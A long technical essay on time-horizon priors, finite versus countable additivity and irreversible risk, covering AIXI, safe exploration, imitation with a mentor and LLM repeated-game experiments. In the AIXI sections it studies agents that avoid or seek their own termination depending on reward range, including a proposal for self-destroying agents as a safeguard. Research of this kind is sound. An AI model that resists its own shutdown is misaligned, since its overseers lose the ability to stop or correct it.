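The button differs from the apple because pressing it removes all later choices. A patient agent must therefore predict what it will do if it waits, but any settled prediction conflicts with what it should then do. Suppose it would press at step 50 if it got that far. This is right only if it expects never to press later, since otherwise waiting would be better. But by the same reasoning it should press at step 51, so waiting at step 50 was better after all. Suppose instead that it would never press. Then it should press at step 50, since that gets 0.98 instead of nothing.

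An agent that always means to wait would do better if it sometimes pressed by accident. If it has a 0.001 probability of doing so at each step, it is certain to press eventually, and its average reward is about 0.993. Accidents would harm Eve, because, as Arntzenius and colleagues note, even a tiny, independent chance of taking each piece makes her certain to take infinitely many.

Countable additivity does not always provide a best step either. Suppose an agent is deciding when to press a button, and its prior over its horizon follows Laplace's rule. By waiting from step n to step n + 1, it loses less than 1 unit of reward at a single step and gains 1/(n(n + 1)) at every step after that. The expected number of later steps is infinite, so waiting is always better, and the agent will still be waiting when the run ends, as it is certain to do. A finite expected horizon is enough to prevent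 this, because the expected reward from pressing then falls to zero as the agent waits longer.

### Monotone continuity

The choice between finite and countable additivity also appears as an axiom about preferences. Villegas stated it for comparisons of probability in 1964, and the economist Kenneth Arrow used it in a theory of choice published in 1971. It is called monotone continuity:

Suppose you prefer option A to option B. Let E₁, E₂, E₃, … be events such that each includes the next and no outcome belongs to all of them. Change A so that it leads to some fixed catastrophe if Eₙ happens. If n is large enough, you still prefer the changed A to B.

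(The axiom also requires the preference to survive if B leads to some fixed benefit when Eₙ happens.)

Let Eₙ be the event that T is finite but later than n. These events shrink as n grows, and no value of T belongs to all of them. The axiom therefore implies that if a catastrophe is confined to later and later steps, it must eventually stop affecting the choice.

The two agents give the steps the same probabilities, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, but the second also puts a weight of 1/4 beyond every named step. Suppose plan A is worth 1 unit more than plan B but loses 10 units if the irreversible event happens after step n. The first agent's expected loss is 10/2ⁿ⁺¹, which is 1.25 units for n = 2 and 0.625 for n = 3, so it chooses plan A from n = 3 on. The second agent's expected loss is more than 2.5 units for every n, so it rejects plan A even if the danger begins only after step 10¹⁰⁰.

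If the prior puts probability G beyond every named step, a loss of K units after step n produces an expected loss of at least G × K, however large n is. If G is positive, then for any given advantage, some finite K makes the expected loss larger, so the axiom fails. If G is zero, the expected loss from any finite K tends to zero as n grows.

Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, derives a person's probabilities from preferences between simple bets, without assuming that the person maximises expected utility. His axioms yield a unique finitely additive probability, and adding a version of monotone continuity makes it countably additive. Under this version, if you would rather bet on some event Y than on any of the growing events X₁, X₂, X₃, …, you must also be willing to bet on Y rather than on their union. The second agent breaks this rule. It would rather bet on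 an event of probability 0.6 than on "T is at most n" for any n, since those events all have probabilities below 1/2, but it prefers a bet on "T is finite", which has probability 3/4, to the bet on the 0.6 event.

Neth wants the axiom mainly because many theorems about agents converging to similar opinions require countable additivity. That is a reason to hope for countably additive beliefs, but someone who gives positive probability to times beyond every named step has no independent reason to accept the axiom.

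A familiar objection to monotone continuity is that it implies that anyone who prefers one cent to nothing should also prefer one cent with a small enough chance of death to nothing. Many people find this shocking, although they accept small risks of death whenever they cross a road on a trivial errand. Their behaviour supports the axiom when the probability of the catastrophe becomes tiny, but it is no evidence against the second agent, for whom postponing the danger never brings its probability below 1/4.

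Dong-Xuan and Bich assume that a project worth doing is still worth doing if it begins one period later. With monotone continuity, their criterion can use only exponential discounting sequences as weights on time. Without it, Banach limits are also allowed. If they require instead that a worthwhile project remain acceptable after any finite reordering of its effects, only purely finitely additive weights are allowed.

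### Chichilnisky's criterion

The economist Graciela Chichilnisky rejects both discounting and complete patience. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, a loss 200 years from now counts for about 1/17,000 of the same loss today, which makes it hard to justify spending much on the safe storage of nuclear waste. But rules based on long-run averages ignore any finite number of generations, including everyone alive now. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development* (1996), she therefore proposed two axioms, "no dictatorship of the present" and "no dictatorship of the future".

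A ranking of reward streams is a dictatorship of the present if, whenever it places one stream above another, there is some step after which no changes to either stream could reverse the order. Discounting has this property when rewards stay between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the steps after step 459 together have less than 1 per cent of the total weight. A ranking is a dictatorship of the future if changes to any finite number of steps never affect it, as with a Banach limit. The first axiom, which rules out a dictatorship of the present, therefore forbids much the same thing that monotone continuity requires.

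In 2000 she proposed similar axioms for choice under uncertainty, with common events in place of the present and rare events in place of the remote future. A ranking neglects rare events if every strict preference stays the same when outcomes change only on sufficiently improbable events. Expected utility neglects rare events in this sense when utilities are bounded and probabilities are countably additive. Her axioms rule out such neglect, so a catastrophe could keep influencing a choice as its probability approached zero.

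The criterion that satisfies her axioms for time has two parts:

V = θ × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …) + (1 − θ) × L(r)

Here θ is between 0 and 1, the weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … are positive and add up to 1, and L depends only on the long run, like a Banach limit. This split is from the Yosida-Hewitt theorem, applied to the importance of steps instead of their probability. Chichilnisky proved that every continuous criterion that satisfies the axioms has this form if the trade-off rate between rewards at different steps does not depend on how large the rewards are.

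In Chichilnisky's main example, an economy depends on a forest that survives only if people invest in it during each of the first N periods. Otherwise the trees die out irreversibly K periods later, and every period after that has zero utility. Chichilnisky (2010) reports in *Sustainable development* that for every discount factor, there are values of N and K for which discounting lets the forest die.

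Suppose, for instance, that γ = 0.99, N = 100 and K = 400, that the investment costs 0.02 units per period, and that the forest yields 1 unit in every period after the 500th. The discounted cost is about 0.0127 and the discounted benefit about 0.0066, so a discounting planner does not invest. Under the two-part criterion with θ = 0.9, the cost is 0.0114 and the benefit is 0.106, so the planner invests and the forest survives.

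### Objections to the two-part criterion

*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) points out that a best plan may not exist under this criterion. Even when one does, successive decision-makers who all use the criterion will disagree about which plan is best.

Both problems arise with a simple investment. At a step of its choice, an agent can pay 200 units once and then receive 1 unit at every later step. With γ = 0.99, those later rewards are worth 99 units at the time of payment, so the discounted part always counts against paying. The long-run part always counts in favour. With θ = 0.9, paying at step n is worth

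0.1 − 0.909 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

This is negative until step 220 and positive from step 221 on. It rises towards 0.1 without reaching it, so paying later is always better, yet never paying is worth 0. Suppose the agent plans to pay at step 500, which is worth about 0.094 when evaluated at the start, close to the limit. If it applies the criterion afresh at step 500, paying at once is worth −0.809, so it puts the payment off again.

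The agent could avoid changing its mind by keeping the weights it had at the start. But the discounted weight of the remaining steps shrinks over time, while the long-run weight does not. By step 500, the discounted part is only about 6 per cent of the remaining weight, so the agent is almost completely patient and still has no best time to pay.

Chichilnisky's own results show how limited this approach is. For a resource that renews itself, such as a forest or a fishery, she reports that a best plan exists if and only if the discount rate falls towards zero over time, so none exists with a fixed discount factor. For a resource that cannot renew itself, consumption must eventually tend to zero under every plan. If people value only what they consume, the long-run part of the criterion is zero for every plan, and the criterion gives the same answer as discounting.

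Chichilnisky's two-part criterion also faces the difficulty that, as she accepts, life on Earth will not last forever. If the world ends at a finite date, the long-run part gives weight to periods that never arrive. She replies that the criterion is still a useful guide to long finite horizons. In the renewable-resource problem, a planner who weights all periods equally up to a last date spends a larger share of the time near the criterion's long-run optimum the later that date is.

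She also cites experiments on how people value the future. The implied discount rates were about 15 per cent a year or more for periods of up to five years, 10 per cent for ten years, 5 per cent for 30 to 50 years and 2 per cent for 100 years. She calls this evidence tentative but thinks it fits her criterion better than it fits a constant rate. However, Sozou's argument also implies falling rates for someone who is merely unsure how large a constant hazard is, without placing any weight beyond the finitely numbered steps.

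## What computable and trained agents can believe about time

A machine can hold only beliefs that it can compute. This is a problem for de Finetti's fair lottery, because mathematicians can prove that uniform priors on the step numbers exist but cannot construct one that covers every set of steps. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2024) proves that if a family of events can be built from a countable list of basic events, then no computable probability on that family is merely finitely additive. Sets of step numbers form such a family, with the single steps as the basic events.

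### The computability theorem

Mathematicians call π computable because a program can return a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of it for any n, even though no program can finish printing its digits. A program for a prior must do the same for the probability of any set of steps, including infinite sets. Lopez-Wild therefore supplies the set as an endless list of facts. For step numbers, these are statements such as "step 4 is in the set" and "step 5 is not". The program may run forever, but it must print each estimate after reading finitely many facts, and it cannot take an estimate back.

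Many countably additive priors pass this test. Suppose the step probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the program receives the set of even steps. After reading which of steps 1 to 10 are in the set, it can add up the probabilities of the even ones. The later steps have a total probability of 1/1,024, so the estimate is off by at most that much.

Suppose the prior puts a weight of 0.1 beyond every named step, and the list describes the empty set by marking every step as absent. The right answer is 0, so the program must eventually print an estimate within 0.05 of 0. By then it has read about only finitely many steps, none later than some step m. The same entries could also begin a description of the set of all steps after m, which has a probability of at least 0.1. Given that description, the program would print the same estimate, which would be wrong.

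Lopez-Wild works through a similar case for the fair lottery, and derives the general theorem from the fact that every computable function is continuous. Under a merely finitely additive prior, some sequences of events shrink to the empty set while their probabilities do not approach zero. This violates Kolmogorov's axiom of continuity, so the prior is not continuous in the sense that computability requires.

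Lopez-Wild then argues from the principle that "ought" implies "can". A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has unlimited time and memory, and no person, animal or actual computer can compute more than it can. A bounded agent with coherent beliefs must therefore be countably additive, and more memory or speed would not change this. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) also argue that computable probability theory is a suitable framework for bounded reasoners.

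### How far the theorem reaches

Whether an agent can compute a merely finitely additive probability depends on how it receives its questions. Suppose a rule gives probability 0 to every finite set of steps and probability 1 to every set that leaves out only finitely many. On those sets alone, the rule is a merely finitely additive probability. It is trivial to compute if each question has a finite form, such as "steps 3, 8 and 40" or "all steps except 3, 8 and 40", because the program only has to check whether the question begins with "all steps except". If each set instead arrives as an endless list of which steps are in it and which are not, the rule is uncomputable, because no finite part of the list shows which kind of set it describes.

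Finite questions can cover much more than this. If a set eventually repeats with a fixed period, such as the multiples of ten from step 500 on, a program can calculate its natural density from a finite description. Combining such sets with "and", "or" and "not" gives sets of the same kind, so an agent can compute a uniform prior over all of them. An agent can also compute beliefs about T. The earlier agent that put probability 1/4 beyond every named step can give probability 3/4 that the event will ever happen, and 1/2 − 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ that it will happen by step n.

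Finite descriptions do not help if each set can be described by an arbitrary program that decides whether any given step is in it. Lopez-Wild does not discuss this case, but a standard trick proves it. An opponent writes a program that runs the agent's calculation on the program itself. This program answers "not in the set" for every step until the agent prints an estimate close to 0, and "in the set" for every step after that. If the agent never prints such an estimate, the set is empty and the agent has failed to find its probability, which is 0. If the agent prints one, the set contains all but finitely many steps, and the estimate is wrong.

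An agent that must assign a probability to every set of steps that a program can define therefore cannot have merely finitely additive beliefs. An agent that considers a more limited range of claims can have them, and claims that something happens "eventually" or "by step n" are simple enough to be in that range.

The appeal to "ought implies can" also creates a problem for conditioning, one of the two core rules of Bayesianism. Lopez-Wild notes that conditioning is not always computable either, as Ackerman, Freer and Roy showed in 2019. If agents are exempt from whatever they cannot compute, they are sometimes exempt from conditioning. Lopez-Wild leaves open which rule should replace it.

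### The universal prior on step numbers

A prior can be countably additive but uncomputable. The best-known example is the universal prior, which gives more weight to numbers that a short program can print. Let K(n) be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints n, in a language where no program is the beginning of another. The universal prior gives step n a weight of about 1/2ᴷ⁽ⁿ⁾. Step 10¹⁰⁰ has far more weight than most steps of similar size, because "1 followed by 100 zeros" is a short instruction, while most numbers with 101 digits have no description much shorter than their digits.

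The weights have a finite sum. If a program is written by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of k bits comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. No program is the beginning of another, so at most one can come up, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. The weights add up to no more than the probabilities do, and dividing each weight by their sum gives a countably additive prior.

*Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) studies how quickly the remaining weight shrinks. Let D(k) be the first step after which less than 1/2ᵏ of the weight remains. D(20) is 21 if the step probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and 1,048,576 under Laplace's rule. For the universal prior, D(k) grows faster than any computable function.

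Suppose a program could compute, for every k, a step f(k) after which less than 1/2ᵏ of the weight remains. Then f(k) + 1 could be described by running that program on k and adding 1, which takes a fixed number of bits plus at most about 2 log₂ k bits to specify k. The weight of step f(k) + 1 would therefore be at least c/k² for some positive constant c. For large k, this is more than 1/2ᵏ, which contradicts the assumption about f(k).

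Like every countably additive agent, an agent with the universal prior has a built-in deadline for each level of confidence. However, no single program can compute a step past the deadline for every level of confidence.

According to *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013), the weight that any computable prior leaves after step N is at most a constant times the weight that the universal prior leaves. The universal prior therefore goes as far towards answering de Finetti's complaint as a countably additive prior of this type can, but it still favours steps with short descriptions over others.

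### AIXI and its missing probability

Marcus Hutter's AIXI (2000) is an idealised agent that no computer can run exactly. It uses the same kind of prior for whole environments, covering every environment that a program could simulate and giving more weight to those with shorter programs. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It updates by conditioning and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

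Some of the programs stop producing percepts or get stuck in a loop. No algorithm can pick out exactly the programs that keep producing percepts, so AIXI has to include all the programs. Its predictions therefore form a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of the possible next percepts may add up to less than 1.

A merely finitely additive prior also has probabilities that add up to too little, but its shortfall differs from a semimeasure's. Suppose a semimeasure gives the only two possible next percepts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. The missing 0.2 violates finite additivity, since there are only two possibilities, and it belongs to a definite step, the next one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that adding histories that end after finitely many steps, and giving them the missing weight, produces an ordinary countably additive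 probability.

### Missing probability as death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. On this reading, the agent in the example has a 0.2 chance of dying at the next step. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with reward 0.

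Whether the agent seeks or avoids death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If every reward is reduced by 2, staying alive brings only losses, so the agent dies as soon as it can. Subtracting a constant ordinarily makes no difference to what an agent does. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a safeguard by building agents that would destroy themselves once they became capable enough to do so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would bring its own dangers.

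AIXI does not know its true risk of dying, and its estimate of that risk tends to fall as long as it survives. Martin and colleagues compare the true environment with a safe version in which the same predictions are scaled up to total 1. Every percept is at least as probable in the safe version, so no history the agent survives can raise the odds of the risky one. With a constant hazard of 0.01, each step survived multiplies the odds of the risky version against the safe one by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, those odds have been multiplied by about 0.00004. If the agent goes on surviving, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

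If a million agents face this hazard of 0.01 and start with their confidence split equally between these two hypotheses, about 43 will still be alive after 1,000 steps. Each survivor will be more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is safe, yet will have a 1 per cent chance of dying at the next step.

The survivors have conditioned correctly. Only death could have raised the odds of the risky version, and an agent cannot learn from its own death. It can learn from other irreversible events. For example, a robot arm that pushes an object off a table can see that it did so and learn that the accident was possible, although it can no longer prevent it.

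The growing confidence applies only to actions that the agent takes. Suppose that one action is always safe and another, such as jumping off a cliff, may be deadly. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about jumping, because its history is equally probable whether jumping is deadly or safe. AIXI can therefore remain convinced that a danger it avoids is deadly while coming to dismiss one it meets regularly.

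### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. When a program stops making predictions, the world it was modelling may still go on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. The agent considers every way of distributing that probability over the possible continuations and judges its plans by the worst case.

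If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. This is worth the same as death, so the two interpretations lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices if every possible reward is positive.

In an example of Wyeth and Hutter's, the agent has two actions. The safe one gives a reward of 1. The risky one gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it there is a probability of 1/2 that the predictions end before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 1/2ᵗ, so always taking the safe action is worth

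1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

If the missing probability means death, an agent that always takes the risky action receives the reward at step t with probability 1/2ᵗ. Multiplying this by the weight of the step gives 1/4ᵗ, so the plan is worth

2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3.

If the missing probability means death, the agent should play safe. If it means ignorance, the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Under the risky plan, the agent then gets at least 1 at every step, worth 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at each step that the predictions reach, worth 1/3. The plan's value is therefore 4/3, which is more than the 1 from playing safe, so the agent should take the risk. Wyeth and Hutter note only that the value is higher than under the death interpretation.

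| Treatment of the missing probability | Always risky | Always safe | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, worst possible reward is 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Safe |
| Ignorance, worst possible reward is 1 | 4/3 | 1 | Risky |
| Scaled away, so that the predictions total 1 | 2 | 1 | Risky |

If the predictions stop because the agent is about to be destroyed, the agent in the third row accepts an even chance of destruction at every step, since the worst outcome it considers is a reward of 1. Pessimism protects an agent from an irreversible end only if its list of possible rewards includes one as bad as that end. If the predictions stop because a program is stuck in a loop, the death interpretation makes the agent give up rewards to avoid an end that will not happen. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify judging by the worst case.

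One can also avoid semimeasures. The Alignment Forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* proves that a program can approximate a mixture of all the computable probability measures, which have no shortfall. The program's estimates approach the right values, but it gives no bound on their error. An agent with this prior would have no missing probability to interpret. Its beliefs about an irreversible end would have to come from hypotheses that describe the end as an event, such as entry into a permanent state with a stated reward.

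### Horizons that training sets

AIXI also needs a horizon. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. The paper favours weighting the reward at step k by 1/2ᴷ⁽ᵏ⁾, as in the universal prior, which makes the agent look further ahead than any computable function of its age.

Removing the limit can lead to endless delay, as with the button that had no best time to press. Suppose only holidays bring reward, and an agent earns l days of holiday by first working √l days in a row. With a lifetime of 110 days, it does best to work 10 days and then rest for 100. A longer life makes it worth working longer first, so an agent with an infinite horizon may never rest.

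In most trained agents, the discount factor γ sets the horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that contain all but a chosen fraction of the remaining weight. With γ = 0.99, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 69 steps. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* points out that this horizon is the same at step 1 as at step 1,000,000. If the weight of step k is instead proportional to a power such as 1/k², the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* compares this to people, who at age k seldom plan more than k years ahead.

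Training can also shorten the horizon by accident. Developers usually divide training into episodes and cut each one off after a fixed number of steps. In 2018 Fabio Pardo and colleagues distinguished two reasons for doing this. If the task actually ends at the limit, the agent needs to know how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience, the learning algorithm should add the estimated value of the situation where the episode stopped, rather than treat the future as worthless.

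Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. An endless run is worth 100. If training stops each episode after 100 steps and counts nothing beyond that, the run is worth about 63 at the start of an episode and 9.6 with ten steps left. An agent that cannot see the time has to use one figure for every step of the episode, and the average over those steps is about 37.

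An agent trained in this way behaves as if its run were certain to end by step 100, and damage that appears only later has no effect on its training. If the algorithm adds the value of the future at each cutoff, the agent behaves as if the run had a 1 per cent chance of ending after each step. Both implied priors are countably additive. They describe what training rewards, and the agent may have no internal estimate of when its run will end.

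### Experiments with language models

Developers can tell a language model in words how long a task will last, and several experiments have varied this information. Most use repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

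If another round is always possible, the threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation. In a common version of the game, players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperation is then sustainable if the chance of another round is at least 1/2.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) gave the game a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds. As the chance rose from 10 to 25 per cent, Google's Gemini became less forgiving. Its probability of returning to cooperation fell from 3.4 to 1.7 per cent after the other player had exploited it, and from 20.2 to 12.8 per cent after it had exploited the other player. OpenAI's models became more forgiving over the same range. With the common payoffs, cooperation is sustainable at both levels,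 so theory does not require either change. At 75 per cent, Gemini always defected.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games that had a stated chance of continuing with games that had a known last round. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more, by 1.8 to 3.3 of the game's tokens depending on the sampling temperature, when the ending was random. Smaller models and models without instruction tuning behaved the same in both cases. No model used backward induction. The paper explains that the larger model associates open-ended games with cooperation but does not reason from one round to the next. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) similarly compares continuation probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.75 with a known number of rounds.

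A stated chance of continuing gives the model a complete prior over the horizon, so these experiments test how it responds to a prior that someone else has chosen. Games with an undisclosed ending leave the model to form its own expectations. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, and the players saw the current round number but were told nothing about when the game would end. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 per cent through round 15. The first version of the paper judged this against backward induction. The second version corrected the comparison, because backward induction starts from the last round, which the players did not know.

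Steady cooperation is very weak evidence of how long the players expect a game to last. With the common payoffs, it is consistent with any belief that another round has a probability of at least 1/2, whether the player expects two more rounds or a million. Some models may not have a stable expectation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents that did not know the number of rounds acted as if they were switching at random between short-term and long-term play, and the pattern depended heavily on the model.

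*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses the game closest to a one-time irreversible event. In each period, two agents choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The agents know only that the number of periods is unknown, but the code stops the game after ten. Four models played 20 games in each of four treatments, or 320 games in all. The analysis covers whether the games end in war and how the agents justify their choices.

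None of these experiments measures a prior over time. A direct test would be to ask a model for the probability that a game ends by round 10, by round 100 and by round 1,000, and for the probability that it ever ends. Even consistent answers would not show whether the model's beliefs are countably additive, because any probability left over could lie at rounds later than those tested or beyond every finite round. To tell which, researchers would need to know the rule that produces the model's answers for every round.

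## Bounding the total risk of an irreversible mistake

An agent's designers may not know T, but they can limit the agent's risk at each step. If these limits shrink fast enough, they also cap the total risk, however long the agent runs.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total probability of the irreversible event to at most d, the designers can limit the risk at step n to 6d/(π²n²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6, these limits add up to exactly d. They can be applied to the hazards, because the probability of the event at a step is never larger than the hazard at that step.

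Any other allowances that add up to d also work. For example, the designers could group the steps into blocks that double in length (step 1, steps 2 to 3, steps 4 to 7 and so on), give the kth block a total allowance of 6d/(π²k²), and divide that equally among its steps. The table compares three budgets for d = 0.01.

| Allowance | Step 1 | Step 100 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6d/(π²n²) | 0.0061 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
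| d/2ⁿ | 0.005 | 7.9 × 10⁻³³ | less than 10⁻³⁰¹² |
| Doubling blocks | 0.0061 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ |

For the first n steps, the union bound needs only finite additivity, which gives P(T ≤ n) ≤ d for every n. Extending that bound to the probability that the event ever happens requires countable additivity. Vovk's priors meet every allowance in the table and still make the event certain. If a prior puts weight G beyond every named step, the bound on the total risk is d + G, and tightening the allowances for individual steps cannot reduce G. Someone who accepts only finite additivity can still guarantee that the probability of the event happening within the next billion steps is at most d.

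### Confidence sequences

Designers usually have to estimate risks from data, and their estimates can be wrong. A 95 per cent confidence interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value if the statistician fixes the sample size in advance. Someone who recalculates the interval after every step risks an error each time, and will eventually get an interval that doesn't contain the true value. A confidence sequence avoids this by giving a series of intervals, one for each step, with a 95 per cent chance that all of them contain the true value.

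One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted error among blocks of growing length. A single inequality can cover a whole block because an average over thousands of steps changes little from one step to the next. *Time-Uniform Confidence Spheres for Means of Random Vectors* (2023) uses the budget for doubling blocks, which gives the kth block a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the permitted error. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) traces such bounds to 1967 work by Darling and Robbins.

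The total permitted error is fixed, so tighter intervals at late steps require looser ones early on, as *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out. The best possible width shrinks in proportion to √(log log t / t), where t is the number of observations. According to *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025), methods that achieve this rate tend to give wider intervals at practical sample sizes.

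Many confidence sequences also rely on Ville's inequality. It implies that if a gambler starts with £1, makes only fair bets and never goes into debt, the probability of ever reaching £100 is at most 1/100. The inequality too depends on countable additivity. Under one of Vovk's priors, the event has probability zero of happening at the next step, so a free ticket that pays £99 if it does is a fair bet. A gambler who takes such a ticket at every step is certain to reach £100.

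### A fixed risk per step

If the hazard never falls below some positive number, the hazards sum to infinity, so the event is certain to happen. A fixed limit on the risk per step therefore cannot make endless operation safe unless the actual risk falls well below the limit over time.

A fixed limit on the hazard at each step does bound the total risk over a stated number of steps. If the hazard is never more than one in 100 million per step, the total risk over a million steps is at most 1 per cent. But if the operators keep renewing the deployment for another million steps, and each period carries the full 1 per cent risk, the mistake is more likely than not to have happened after 69 periods.

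An agent that runs indefinitely therefore has to ration its risks. If the limit on total risk is d = 0.01, the union bound allows 10,000 uses of an action that carries a one-in-a-million risk each time. After that, the agent needs either a safer action or evidence that this one is safer than it thought.

### Exploration and traps

Trying unfamiliar actions uses up this ration. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and show that an agent guaranteed to learn optimal behaviour everywhere will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself.

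Their standard of success is fairly low. In every computable environment, the agent's expected future reward must approach the best still achievable from its current position. An agent already in a trap meets this standard if it has no better option there.

Suppose the agent tries some course of action n times and then gives it up for good. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one up to that point, but in which one more attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent would never find this out, so it would not be optimal in that environment. To be optimal in every computable environment, it has to keep trying everything, including actions that might destroy it. If each attempt at such an action has at least a fixed chance ε > 0 of destroying the agent, and it never stops trying, it is certain to be destroyed eventually.

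The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent that can no longer destroy itself has probably lost much of its power to act.

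The proof shows that each exact number of attempts has probability zero, then explicitly uses countable additivity to infer that a finite number of attempts also has probability zero. Under finite additivity alone, the number of attempts could be finite and yet certain to exceed any given n. The agent's chance of surviving would still be zero, because it would be at most (1 − ε)ⁿ for every n.

A Bayesian agent such as AIXI can avoid this outcome because it may stop exploring. In an example from the same paper, a safe action always pays 1/2. Another action either never pays, or pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step from then on. The agent gives "never" probability 1/2 and has a discount factor of 0.9. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of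 "never" rises to 102/103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.46. The agent gives up because its prior is countably additive, which makes a very late start improbable. It may miss a large reward, but it also avoids any traps that further exploration would have led to.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The agent asks the mentor to act when it expects to learn a lot from the result. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, but this approach is only as safe as the mentor.

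### Imitation without resets

An agent can also imitate a trusted demonstrator. Earlier theorems about imitation assumed that learning happens in episodes and restarts after each one, so a driving program, for example, could start over after a crash. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves results for an imitator that never restarts.

The imitator has a countable list of possible models of the demonstrator, with positive prior weights that add up to 1. At each step, it considers only the leading models, where a model is leading if its current probability is at least α times the total probability of all models ranked at least as high, including itself. The imitator takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator for help with the remaining probability. For example, if one leading model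 gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3, and asks for help with probability 0.2.

The theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the list with some prior weight w. The main safety result also assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

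With probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model stays among the leading models forever. The probability of asking for help also tends to zero. If there are A possible actions, the cubes of these probabilities have an expected sum of at most

s = A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Now take any bad event that would happen within t steps with probability p if the demonstrator chose every action. With the imitator in charge, the probability that this event happens while the true model stays among the leading models is at most

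t²s / (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²s/(27p).

This bound tends to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the bound for a single step is below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰, and the bound for 1,000 steps is below 1 only if p is less than about 10⁻⁷³⁰⁰⁰⁰. The bound also grows with t, so it does not limit the total risk of an endless run. It does show that imitation without resets can, in principle, preserve the rarity of an event.

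The imitator did much better in a small experiment. It chose restaurants for a travel agency's clients, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million models and ran for 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left.

The main objection is that a small w makes the limit on requests for help very large. The designers must set α well below w to keep the true model among the leading ones, so the limit grows roughly as 1/w⁴. A commenter on the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which presents the paper, gave an example with N equally probable models and N decisions in which any safe imitator would have to ask every time. The number of questions in that example grows as 1/w, and the commenter thought that w could be smaller than 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

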